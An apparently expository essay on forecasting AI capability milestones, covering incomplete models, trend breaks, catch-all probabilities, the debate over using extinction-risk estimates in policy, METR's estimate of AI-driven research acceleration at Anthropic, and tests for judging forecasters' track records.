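A forecaster has to assume something about how outcomes arise to say anything informative about one date. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) notes that worst-case methods usually give guarantees only for short-term forecasts, because longer-term forecasts leave too little data to learn from. A Bayesian forecaster who has learned the right model can rely on it arbitrarily far ahead, but only if that model was among those considered from the start.

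Kosoy works between these two extremes. An incomplete model describes some features of the outcomes and leaves the rest open. For example, it might require every second outcome to repeat the one before, without restricting the others. Mathematically, it is a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete models meeting some technical conditions, a single forecasting method converges to every true model on the list. The parts left open may even depend on the forecasts. The method extends the idea behind defensive forecasting by setting prices in an imaginary prediction market so that the gamblers as a group can't profit.

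An incomplete model can give a range of probabilities for a single date. Suppose a forecaster assumes only that, if the milestone hasn't arrived by the start of a quarter, its chance of arriving during that quarter is between 10% and 40%. The chance that it arrives within a year is then between 1 − 0.9⁴ and 1 − 0.6⁴, or 34% to 87%. The range is wide, but unlike a bound on average error, it applies to this milestone. The forecaster can't use the convergence theorem to confirm the assumed limits, because the theorem describes what happens in the long run and the milestone will arrive only once.

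A forecaster can also assume a limit on how quickly the doubling time changes. METR's published doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6 while the best measured horizon rose from about one hour to 40. That is an average fall of about 12% per doubling over 5.3 doublings. Suppose each doubling takes at most 15% more or less time than the one before. Starting from 40 hours on 20 November, the best horizon then reaches 160 hours between about 10 May and 16 August 2027. Reaching 1,280 hours from the same start takes between 11 and 28 months.

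These dates follow arithmetically from the assumed drift limit, so they are only as reliable as that limit. A 10% limit would have been too tight for the past two years, and any such limit excludes a jump by assumption. The calculation also treats the 40-hour reading as exact. It is still useful to the planner because it shows that, under a 15% limit, the milestone could arrive either before or after the question closes on 30 June.

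Most forecasters rely on a different assumption, that a good record will continue. Höltgen asks why it should, and answers with a theorem about samples. Suppose a large population of forecasts has an average error of 0.2, with the probabilities too high. Someone who checks a sample might see an error below 0.05 and wrongly conclude that the forecasts are well calibrated. The share of samples this misleading is at most

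exp(−½ × *d* × 0.15²)

where *d* is the size of the sample and 0.15 is the gap between the two errors. That is 10.5% for 200 forecasts and 0.4% for 500. For 12 forecasts it is 87%, so a good record over three years of quarterly questions proves very little.

The theorem also applies only if past and future forecasts can be treated as samples from the same population. A forecaster who suspects a trend break has a specific reason to doubt this. Höltgen thinks a good track record still gives some reason to trust a single forecast, though perhaps a small one. He considers calibration too much to hope for when there are only a few high-stakes decisions.

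### The dispute over probabilities in policy

Governments have to act on AI before these uncertainties are resolved, and people disagree about whether probabilities should guide them. The sharpest dispute is over the risk that AI causes human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. They see three ways to justify a probability and think all three fail for extinction risk.

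Forecasters could start from similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. They could calculate from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroids, but no theory of AI progress and governance is reliable enough. Or they could offer a personal judgement and point to their track record. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The experts' upper quartile was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

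Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a track record could show who is right about such small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, it takes about a hundred million forecasts to reliably tell who is better using log loss, and about a trillion using the Brier score. This overstates the difficulty somewhat, because judges can ask both forecasters the same questions. A rough calculation then gives about 100,000 forecasts for either score, which is still far more than anyone will make about AI.

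The strongest replies defend probabilities as a way to reason and communicate. Hickman (2024) argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that they are useful even for unique events and can inform policy. Readers interpret phrases such as "negligible risk" differently, while a number can be compared with later numbers. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, forecasters on the platform Metaculus raised their probability of an invasion from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators contradicted one another.

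In one of Hickman's examples, someone puts the extinction risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. The last two numbers imply a risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the first estimate. This supports the case for writing down numbers, since nobody could have found the inconsistency if the person had only said "very unlikely". But the inconsistency doesn't show which of the probabilities is wrong.

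The podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (Doom Debates, 2024) objects that the critics misunderstand Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and needs no reference class. But Sempere argues that Bayesian reasoning works well only if the true hypothesis is among those considered, and he suspects that for AI it often isn't. He points out that observers in general failed to predict the rise of large language models.

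Narayanan and Kapoor's policy argument is weaker. They state that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. That is also a probability judgement about an unprecedented event, and it needs the same kind of justification. They reply to such objections by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't reduce the risk of inaction.

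The two sides are much closer on capability milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting milestones is achievable and meaningful, and that skill at forecasting past milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting future ones. Their main concern is that the questions may not measure what matters. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machine intelligence would match humans before 2040, but only because the question defined a match by performance on graduate exams. Probabilities are therefore better suited to the month-long project than to extinction, if the question tests real projects and the forecaster has a record on smaller milestones.

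The same two writers recommend robust policies instead of risk probabilities. Such policies remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions are wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* lists early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, among others. The writers admit that some other measures they favour, such as promoting open model releases, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A government considering those measures still has to ask how likely such an AI is.

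Governments already plan with scenarios that have no probabilities attached, such as the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). According to an OECD paper reported on by The Northlines, progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate until 2030, and there is too little evidence to dismiss any of these. Sempere warns that scenario planning could be worse than forecasting, because it may assume even more about how events will unfold and give planners no way to notice that every scenario is wrong. Planners also can't work out what to do from a list of scenarios.

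### Choosing without a probability

Minimax regret is a rule for making that choice. For each action and outcome, the planner calculates the shortfall, which is how much worse the action turns out than the best action for that outcome. The planner then picks the action whose worst shortfall is smallest. Suppose preparing for a milestone costs 2 and averts a loss of 10 if the milestone arrives.

| Action | Shortfall if it arrives | Shortfall if it doesn't | Worst shortfall |
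|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Don't prepare | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 8 |

Following the rule means preparing. A planner who uses probabilities compares the cost of 2 with an expected loss of 10*p* and prepares if *p* is above 20%.

With two actions and two outcomes, minimax regret leads to the same decision as giving the milestone a 50% probability. The planner prepares whenever preparing costs less than half the loss it would avert. 50% was also the safest single forecast, and in both cases it doesn't depend on the evidence. A planner following this rule would also prepare for an alien landing if the costs were the same. The planner therefore has to decide beforehand which outcomes are worth listing, which is itself a rough judgement of probability.

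Minimax regret still depends on an estimate of the losses. If preparation would avert a loss of only 3, the worst shortfalls are 2 for preparing and 1 for waiting, so waiting minimises the worst-case regret. Losses also add up when a planner applies the rule to many unlikely events. Suppose there are 20 separate decisions with the original losses, each about an event with a 10% chance, and the forecasts are calibrated, so two of the events happen. A planner who follows minimax regret prepares every time and loses 40, while one who follows the probabilities never prepares and loses 20. Höltgen recommends maximising expected value for large sets of comparable decisions like these, and more caution when the stakes are high and the decisions are few.

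A planner who trusts only a range of probabilities can combine the two approaches by choosing the option with the smaller worst-case expected shortfall within that range. Suppose the range is 5% to 30%. Preparing is worst at 5%, where it costs 2 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5, a shortfall of 1.5. Waiting is worst at 30%, where the expected loss is 3, a shortfall of 1 compared with preparing. The planner should therefore wait, although a probability of 30% alone would justify preparing. With the 34% to 87% range from the incomplete model, preparing is better at every probability.

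For a 160-hour reading by the end of June, the planner prepares under both rules, whichever side is right about the probabilities. The trend forecast of 50% is well above the 20% at which preparing becomes worthwhile, and it could be almost 30 percentage points too high without changing the decision. For a 320-hour reading by the same date, the ladder gives 12%, so a planner who trusts that number waits, while one who follows minimax regret prepares. The choice depends on whether 12% allows enough for progress that the trend can't predict.

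## Allowing for jumps that no model predicted

Two events in November 2026 surprised AI forecasters. METR reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic far more than many of them had expected, and a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859. Forecasters had described both kinds of event but thought them unlikely to happen so soon.

### A speed-up with less than a 4% chance

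The AI Futures Project bases its dates on a simulation in which AI systems gradually take over AI research. In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast when a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They estimated this from METR's time horizons, revenue, and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The three methods gave similar dates, and the group were somewhat more confident than before but still very uncertain.

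The simplest uplift method assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that programmers would become dispensable when uplift reached 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Anthropic staff had reported an average uplift of 4, and their surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Those numbers give May 2027. Kokotajlo chose a lower uplift and a longer doubling time partly out of respect for colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly, and the group suspected that staff overestimate how much AI helps them.

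METR published its findings on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was now speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up at least that large in November at less than 4%. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" (AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers) would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters in the group now expect one in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress down.

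### What METR found at Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with staff. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR rounded its overall judgement to "around twice" for well-specified tasks and said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

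Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is much more tentative.

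A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace of 1, and adding 80% of that increase, or 0.72, to the old pace gives the 1.7. But if the true pace is 1.4, AI's contribution is only about 1.3, and the event given a low probability in the August forecast hasn't happened. Someone who started at 4% would need evidence 24 times as likely with a 1.7-fold speed-up as without one to reach even odds. The published range is too wide to provide that evidence by itself.

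Anthropic said it had redacted most of the stronger evidence because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust its judgement.

Private information may also explain part of the surprise. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR also thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But some evidence was public before November. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential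 RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) is surprised that the news surprised so many people, since a document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

### A prize problem solved early

The second surprise concerned the Millennium Prize Problems. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues published the first report from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys several hundred experts every month. The experts' median forecast was a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the problems by 2040. A quarter of them gave more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems since a foundation named them in 2000. A year after the report came out, the Riemann hypothesis became the second to be solved.

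The 60% forecast for 2040 did reasonably well, with a log loss of 0.51 nats, but the milestone's arrival in 2026 was surprising. If the chance were the same every year, 60% over 15 years would mean about 6% in the first year. The same calculation gives at least 10% for the most confident quarter of experts and at most 2% for the least confident quarter. Experts who expected the chance to rise as AI improved would have given 2026 an even lower chance.

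Raising the constant rate is an awkward fix, because an expert who gave the first year a 50% chance would have had to be 99.997% sure of a solution by 2040. A more natural forecast would have put a lot of probability on the next few years and left some for the possibility that the remaining problems are far beyond AI. But an event with a 6% chance happens about once in 17 tries, so we can't conclude from one early proof that the experts were wrong.

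### Sorting the causes

A forecast can miss because a number in the model was wrong, because the model's structure was wrong, or because the measure changed. Forecasters need to know which of these happened, because a more accurate doubling time won't fix a model that leaves out AI's effect on research, and improving the model won't help if evaluators replace the test.

| Forecast | What happened | Most likely cause |
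|---|---|---|
| LEAP, spring 2026: the best 80% time horizon will be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Wrong parameter |
| LEAP, late 2025: the best score on a hard coding test will be 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed | Partly the measure |
| LEAP, published November 2025: 60% for a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Solved in November 2026 | Wrong model, or an unlikely early success |
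| AI Futures Project, August 2026: under 4% for a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | METR's estimate implies about 1.7 | Unsettled |

The first miss is the easiest to explain, because the median forecast was equivalent to using an outdated doubling time, though the median panellist may not have used one. When the Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching the forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year would take 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or about seven months per doubling. That matches METR's estimate from March 2025, but newer data had already lowered the estimate to about four months.

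The coding forecast is harder to judge because the test was small. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the result as evidence that experts underestimate progress. A comment below the post notes that the relevant set had only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% was about two problems, so it missed by three. The four earlier models had together solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 increased the number that any AI could solve by only two. The experts probably did underestimate progress, but by much less than it seems from the percentages.

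A forecast can also change for several reasons at once. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives several reasons for moving Kokotajlo's median date for replacing human programmers to mid-2028. Among other changes, he switched to METR's new tasks, assumed a faster doubling time, and cut the 80% time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that last change alone makes the date more than six months earlier, although it has nothing to do with how fast AI is improving.

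The AI Futures Project has not settled what went wrong in August. The model could produce a 1.7-fold speed-up with some settings, which suggests that a parameter was wrong. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. They also considered changing the model's structure but reached no strong conclusion.

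The group's comparisons with its own scenario also need care. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, later revised to about 75%. In November, the group wrote that the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The February figure averages many measurable predictions, while the November one concerns AI's effect on the speed of research at a single company, so progress could be behind the scenario on the first measure and ahead on the second.

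### A catch-all forecast

A forecaster can revise parameters and fix measures beforehand, but can't write down a model nobody has thought of. A catch-all forecast reserves some probability for that case. The forecaster mixes the model's probability *p* with an uninformed forecast of 0.5, giving the latter a weight *w*:

new forecast = (1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × 0.5

With a weight of 10%, the 4% forecast becomes 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 8.6%.

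| | Log loss at 4% | Log loss at 8.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 3.22 | 2.45 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Using the mixture raises the forecaster's log loss by 0.05 nats if there is no speed-up and lowers it by 0.77 nats if there is one, so it improves the expected score when the true chance of a speed-up is above about 6%. The mixture also makes it easier to change one's mind. Starting from 8.6%, the forecast reaches even odds once the evidence is about 11 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it is not, compared with 24 times without the mixture.

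A catch-all of 0.5 is too crude to use on every question. It raises the model's near-zero probabilities to at least 5%, so a forecaster with 100 such questions would expect at least five of the events to happen. It also gives an event the same 5% whether the deadline is next week or next year.

When the outcome is a measurement, the forecaster can use a catch-all that gives less probability to results further from the trend. Suppose the trend's median for the best time horizon on 30 June 2027 is 160 hours. The catch-all could give a 50% chance of at least 160 hours and halve the chance with each further doubling, which gives 25% for at least 320 hours and 6% for at least 1,280 hours. Giving this catch-all a weight of 10% raises the chance of at least 1,280 hours from about 0.02% to 0.6%. The flat version would raise it to 5%, which is hard to defend for five doublings in seven months.

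The weight given to jumps that no model predicted is also a judgement. If the forecaster adjusts it as results come in, as with the weights on the rival models, it needs a minimum so that it doesn't fall too low after a long period without jumps.

### How often trends break

The trend ladder gives a 12% probability of a 320-hour reading by the end of June, and the planner in the earlier example prepares only if the probability is above 20%. Adding the flat catch-all raises the forecast to 16%, still below that threshold. To see whether a trend break could change the forecast more, the forecaster needs to estimate how often breaks happen and how large they are.

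The record contains one or two breaks in trend, depending on who is counting. In 2024, reasoning models roughly doubled the rate at which the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising. *METR time horizons* describes the same change as growth speeding up from about threefold per year before 2024 to about tenfold per year. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 looks like a second break.

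In a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist argues that the two accelerations are the same break. The 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until a year later, when Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled. If the whole field had sped up twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, which it isn't. Large-scale training for reasoning may have paid off later at Anthropic. METR thinks AI now causes most of the acceleration, which counts against this argument, but its reasons are redacted. The argument is strong enough that a forecaster should hesitate to count two independent breaks.

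METR's series covers almost eight years, so one break in that time is a rate of 0.13 a year and two are a rate of 0.26. Suppose each break doubles the pace and can come at any moment between November's 40-hour reading and 30 June. If there is a break, the chance of reaching 320 hours in time is about 51%, given the spread that the ladder implies.

| Breaks since 2019 | Chance of a break by 30 June | Chance of 320 hours by 30 June |
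|---|---|---|
| None assumed | 0% | 12% |
| One | 8% | 15% |
| Two | 15% | 18% |

The planner still waits in all three cases, but the margin is small. One break every 2.7 years would justify preparing, and the data can't rule out that rate, since two breaks in eight years are compatible with anything from one break in 32 years to almost one a year. Breaks can also slow progress. *METR time horizons* predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once training for reasoning uses a sizable share of all computing power. If half of all breaks halve the pace, the 18% falls to 14%. The ladder's spread may also already include some allowance for breaks, in which case the table counts it twice.

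By assuming a constant yearly chance of a break, this method brings back the stable pattern that the forecaster had stopped assuming, but applies it to changes in the growth rate instead of growth itself. The record of breaks can't confirm that the chance is constant, just as the record of horizons couldn't confirm the straight line. If AI increasingly speeds up AI research, breaks could become more frequent, and a forecaster who models that needs to assume how quickly their frequency changes.

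Still, the assumption matters less here. Doubling the break rate from 0.13 to 0.26 changes the forecast by three percentage points, while choosing between METR's January doubling times moved the date of the month-long project by 17 months. The break rate matters far more for a milestone several years away, because several breaks could occur by then.

### Sudden steps in other technologies

Eight years of AI data is too little to learn much from about rare events, so it helps to look at other technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, examined nearly 40 trends, such as the height of buildings, the speed of travel and the power of explosives. It found ten clear cases in which a single advance moved a measure more than 100 years ahead of its previous trend. They include the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858, the first non-stop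 flight across the Atlantic in 1919 and the first nuclear weapons.

About a third of the trends contained at least one such step. That is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain one. The rate also depends on whether one counts large steps per year or per new record. Grace found about one large step per trend per thousand years, which would make the chance for AI about 0.1% a year. But 1.4% of new records were large steps. With a new record every 55 days, as in METR's series in 2025, that would make the chance about 9% a year. Both numbers come from the same history, and a forecaster can't tell from it whether to measure AI progress in years or in records.

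The definition also fits AI poorly. A step worth 100 years of progress at METR's old pace would be more than 170 doublings, but the AI advances that upset forecasts were worth months or perhaps a year or two of progress. So the historical count is good evidence that enormous steps happen in some technologies, but weak evidence about the smaller steps that matter for forecast dates in 2027.

Another difficulty is that a jump can appear on one metric but not on another. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosives by energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

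### Jumps that come from the scoring

AI researchers had a similar dispute in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It defined an ability as emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3's accuracy on simple arithmetic stayed near zero until the version with 13 billion parameters.

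Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often produces the jump. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each symbol right independently with probability *q*, its score is *q*¹⁰.

| Chance per symbol | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
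| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on one large benchmark appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. Many of the jumps disappeared under smoother scoring methods.

A forecaster can use this by tracking the chance per symbol and calculating when the strict score will rise sharply. But a planner may care about the strict score itself. If a software project fails when any of its ten stages fails, the last column shows what the planner will see. The jump is then real for the planner, though a forecaster who has been tracking the individual stages can predict it.

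Newer work suggests that some surprises can remain even when scores are smooth. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models many times on the same tasks, changing only the random starting point. Some runs learned the task and others failed, with few in between, so one series of increasingly large models could improve smoothly while another jumped. The share of successful runs changed gradually with size. Experiments on small models can't establish that frontier models behave this way. If they do, a forecaster could know that success is becoming more likely without knowing which run will succeed. Developers train very few models at the largest scale, so one lucky run could look like a break in the trend.

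The accelerations since 2024 are hard to explain by all-or-nothing scoring alone, because Epoch AI found them on three of its four measures, including the logarithm of the time horizon, which changes gradually with ability. It is unclear whether Anthropic's recent progress is a single jump or a faster pace. If it is a jump worth six months of progress, an old forecast will stay six months behind. If the pace has doubled, the forecast will be six months behind after six months and 18 months behind after 18 months.

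Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are compatible with a single step at Claude Mythos and no change of pace afterwards, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that an intermediate explanation also fits well, with a step at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one. There are too few data points to distinguish this from METR's explanation, which has no step and a pace 1.9 times the old one. A forecaster can include both in the pool of forecasting models, since they make different predictions for 2027.

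### Neither what nor when

One objection to a catch-all is that it doesn't specify what will happen or when. A planner told there is a 5% chance of "something else" can't use that to decide whom to hire or what rule to write. Forecasters could also use the catch-all to excuse a failed forecast, because it covers any outcome they didn't predict.

The second complaint is easy to answer. A catch-all slightly worsens the forecaster's score on every question where nothing unusual happens, so one that is too large will worsen the overall score. The forecaster also has to include it in the published probability beforehand, so someone who said 4% in August can't claim in November to have meant 8.6%.

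The first complaint is correct about surprises that nobody has described, but both of November's surprises had been described beforehand. AI speeding up AI research is the central idea of the AI 2027 scenario, written by the same group that gave it less than a 4% chance for November, and LEAP included a question about Millennium Prize Problems. In both cases, a catch-all would have corrected overconfidence about timing. That correction can change a decision. If preparing for the speed-up costs 2 and averts a loss of 30, it is worthwhile when the probability is above 6.7%, so a planner waits at 4% and prepares at 8.6%.

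The direction of past errors gives a little more guidance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. A forecaster might therefore put more of the catch-all on early arrival than on late. Putting all of it there would be a mistake, because *AI 2027* predicted considerably faster progress in 2025 than occurred, and Naam reports slow growth in the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI.

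A catch-all for surprises that nobody has named can justify only general preparation, such as keeping part of a budget uncommitted or agreeing in advance who may act within days if a forecast fails badly. It can't justify a specific date. A forecaster who gives 50% to a 160-hour reading by 30 June and keeps a 10% catch-all still publishes 50%, because the catch-all also gives that reading 50%. The catch-all changes the forecast only for thresholds further out.

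## Judging a forecaster's track record

A planner who can't judge a forecaster's growth curve or catch-all can still check the forecaster's earlier probabilities against what happened. Published records often report calibration, but a forecaster who knows almost nothing about the subject can still be perfectly calibrated.

### Calibration and refinement

Suppose two forecasters give probabilities for the same ten yes-or-no questions, and three of the answers turn out to be yes. Forecaster A says 30% every time. Forecaster B says 80% for those three questions and one other, and 10% for the remaining six.

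Forecaster A gave every event a 30% chance and is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of them happened. Forecaster B is slightly miscalibrated, because 75% of the events given an 80% chance happened, and none of those given 10% did. Yet B has the better Brier score, 0.082 compared with A's 0.21, since lower scores are better.

Foster and Hart (2022) explain such differences in *Calibeating* by splitting the Brier score into two parts. They sort the questions into bins, one for each probability the forecaster used. The calibration part is the average squared gap between a bin's probability and the share *f* of its events that happened. The refinement part is the average variance of the outcomes within each bin, which is *f* × (1 − *f*).

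| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0 | 0.4 × 0.05² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.007 |
| Refinement | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.075 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.082 |

Refinement depends only on how the forecaster sorts the questions into bins, not on the probability given to each bin. Suppose it rains every second day, and a forecaster says 75% before rainy days and 25% before dry ones. The refinement part of their Brier score is 0 and the calibration part is 0.0625. A reader who notices the pattern can correct the probabilities and predict the rain perfectly. No correction could make A's forecasts that accurate, because they don't separate the questions at all. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing expertise with the Brier score instead of calibration alone.

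Splitting the score into calibration and refinement can mislead when the record is short. If B had used ten slightly different probabilities, every bin would contain one question. The refinement part would be 0, and the whole score would count as calibration error. The judge has to round the forecasts to a few values first, and even then a bin with three or four questions reveals little.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

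A stricter test than calibration might seem to solve the problem. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that for a broad class of tests it can't. If an expert who states the true probabilities passes, someone who knows nothing can pass too, on any sequence of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, extended the result to tests that meet these conditions:

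1. Whatever process produces the outcomes, an expert who knows its true probabilities passes with high probability, say 95%.
2. The verdict depends only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made.
3. The forecaster knows the test in advance and may randomise.

An ignorant forecaster can then pass with a probability as close to 95% as they like, however the outcomes turn out.

Sandroni's proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature, which produces the outcomes by some random rule. Whatever the rule, a forecaster who knew it could state its probabilities and would probably pass. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that the forecaster has a single randomised strategy that does about as well without knowing the rule.

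*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) describes a test that a forecaster can easily pass without knowing anything about the outcomes. The forecaster passes by giving the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than a benchmark does. Suppose the benchmark treats three yes-or-no outcomes as fair coin tosses, so each of the eight possible sequences has a probability of 1/8. An ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random and assigns it probability 0 and each of the others 1/7. The forecaster then passes unless the excluded sequence happens, which gives a 7/8 probability of passing. With ten outcomes, the same strategy succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

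But the winning margin is tiny, since 1/7 is only 14% more than 1/8. The judge could instead require the forecaster to give the outcomes at least 20 times the probability that the benchmark gives them. If the outcomes follow the benchmark, an ignorant forecaster has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing, for the same reason as in a betting test. This stricter rule breaks the first condition, because an expert who knows that the outcomes are coin tosses also fails. A planner can accept that, because such an expert has nothing to add to the benchmark. The theorem also doesn't apply to a test that requires a Brier score below 0.15, since an expert who correctly gives coin tosses 50% scores 0.25 and fails.

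The economist Colin Stewart generalised this solution. A judge who starts with beliefs about the process can usually test forecasters effectively, if the test is allowed to fail true experts in cases the judge considered improbable.

### Other ways out

The judge can also drop the second condition by asking in advance for a whole theory that gives the probability of every event after every possible history. The judge can then use predictions such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after" before anyone knows whether it will rain tomorrow. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) presents a test that true experts are likely to pass and that ignorant forecasters can't be sure of passing. A published simulation of AI progress comes fairly close to such a theory, because anyone can run it on histories that haven't happened, while someone who posts a new probability each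 quarter provides much less information.

The judge can also assume that the process belongs to a known class. Pomatto proved that a good test exists exactly when some mixture of the processes in the class makes predictions far from those of each individual process. The judge then compares the forecaster with an imaginary Bayesian who starts from that mixture. This works, for example, for a coin with an unknown but fixed bias. For AI milestones, this approach would bring back the assumption of a stable pattern.

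*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a test in which the forecaster names a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. The test also requires a process with a learnable structure, and the judge has to wait for the date and then for the outcomes.

Comparing forecasters is more practical. Suppose one forecaster repeatedly gives 40% to events that another gives 30%. The frequency of those events can't match both numbers, so at least one forecaster will turn out to be wrong. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) turns this into a test called cross-calibration, which groups questions by the combination of forecasts they received. A true expert passes whatever the others forecast. If a true expert takes part, an ignorant forecaster fails against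 all but a "small" set of processes, though "small", like Belot's "typical", is a topological term.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, explain why a rival makes such a difference. A random choice between several processes is itself a process, and a true expert tested alone might know only that mixture. An informed rival knows which process is generating the outcomes, and so predicts better than someone who knows only the mixture. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that a simple test can identify the informed one of two experts, with any desired precision, after a fixed number of rounds.

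These guarantees assume that one of the experts is informed. Probably nobody knows the true probabilities of AI milestones, so a comparison can show which forecaster has done better, but not that either should be trusted.

### Correcting someone else's forecasts

A forecaster who separates likely events from unlikely ones but gives them the wrong probabilities is still useful. If events given 70% have happened 40% of the time, a reader can replace 70% with 40%. Foster and Hart show that a reader can do this as the forecasts arrive, replacing each one with the past frequency of events that received the same forecast. They call this "calibeating" because, in the long run, it improves on the forecaster's Brier score by the score's entire calibration component, whatever the outcomes.

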